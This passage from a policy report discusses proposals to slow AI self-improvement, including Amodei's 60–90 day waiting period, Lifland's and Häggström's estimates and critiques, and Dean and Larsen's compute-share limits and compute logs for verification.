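### Limiting the process instead

Some proposals try to avoid measuring acceleration. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier.

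The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. This rule needs no count of researchers or chips and no historical baseline. It also sets an absolute limit on how often new models can feed into their successors, about six times a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. But it doesn't limit how much better each new model is.

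A fixed wait slows progress more as research gets faster. If each generation takes 180 days to develop and nothing useful happens during a 60-day wait, the cycle grows to 240 days and progress slows by a quarter. If a generation takes only 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle to 90 days and progress slows by two thirds. These slowdowns are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

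Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the 60–90 day wait would delay AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland describes both estimates as highly uncertain. He welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait.

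Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even assuming that AI would need six more generations once it began to improve itself, in which case the six waits would add at most 84 days.

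A waiting period still needs clear definitions. Otherwise, a developer could split one large upgrade into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also let a safety team use the new model on work that happens to improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen think their compute log could help verify the wait. The log links each research job to the agent that started it, so an auditor could check whether the new model was used for capabilities work during that period.

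Their main proposal is to reduce the share of compute that goes to capabilities work, in their example from 66 to 20 percent. With a compute exponent of 0.45 and no change in labour, research would run at about 58 percent of its original speed. That could fall to about 30 percent if agents did all the labour, since their compute would be cut by the same fraction. The proportional slowdown is the same for large and small developers if their exponents are the same.

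However, a limit on the share is an intensity limit. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 20 percent of the total will equal its old capabilities compute after about ten months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount of compute directly. Such a cap would restrict the largest developers most, while a smaller rival could keep growing until it reached the cap.

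Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute shares in documents where false reporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. Lifland favours compute caps too. Lifland says Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. That approach targets dangerous capabilities more directly, but it requires someone to decide whether the safety work is good enough. Lifland accepts that a government should have this power but doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet support uncontroversial decisions.

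Caps and waiting periods reduce the need for acceleration figures but don't remove it. An agency that can extend a 60-day wait to 120 days has to decide when to do so, and a company that wants a shorter wait will argue that its progress is no faster than before. To judge either case, the agency would need a measure of overall pace that includes the company's unreleased models.
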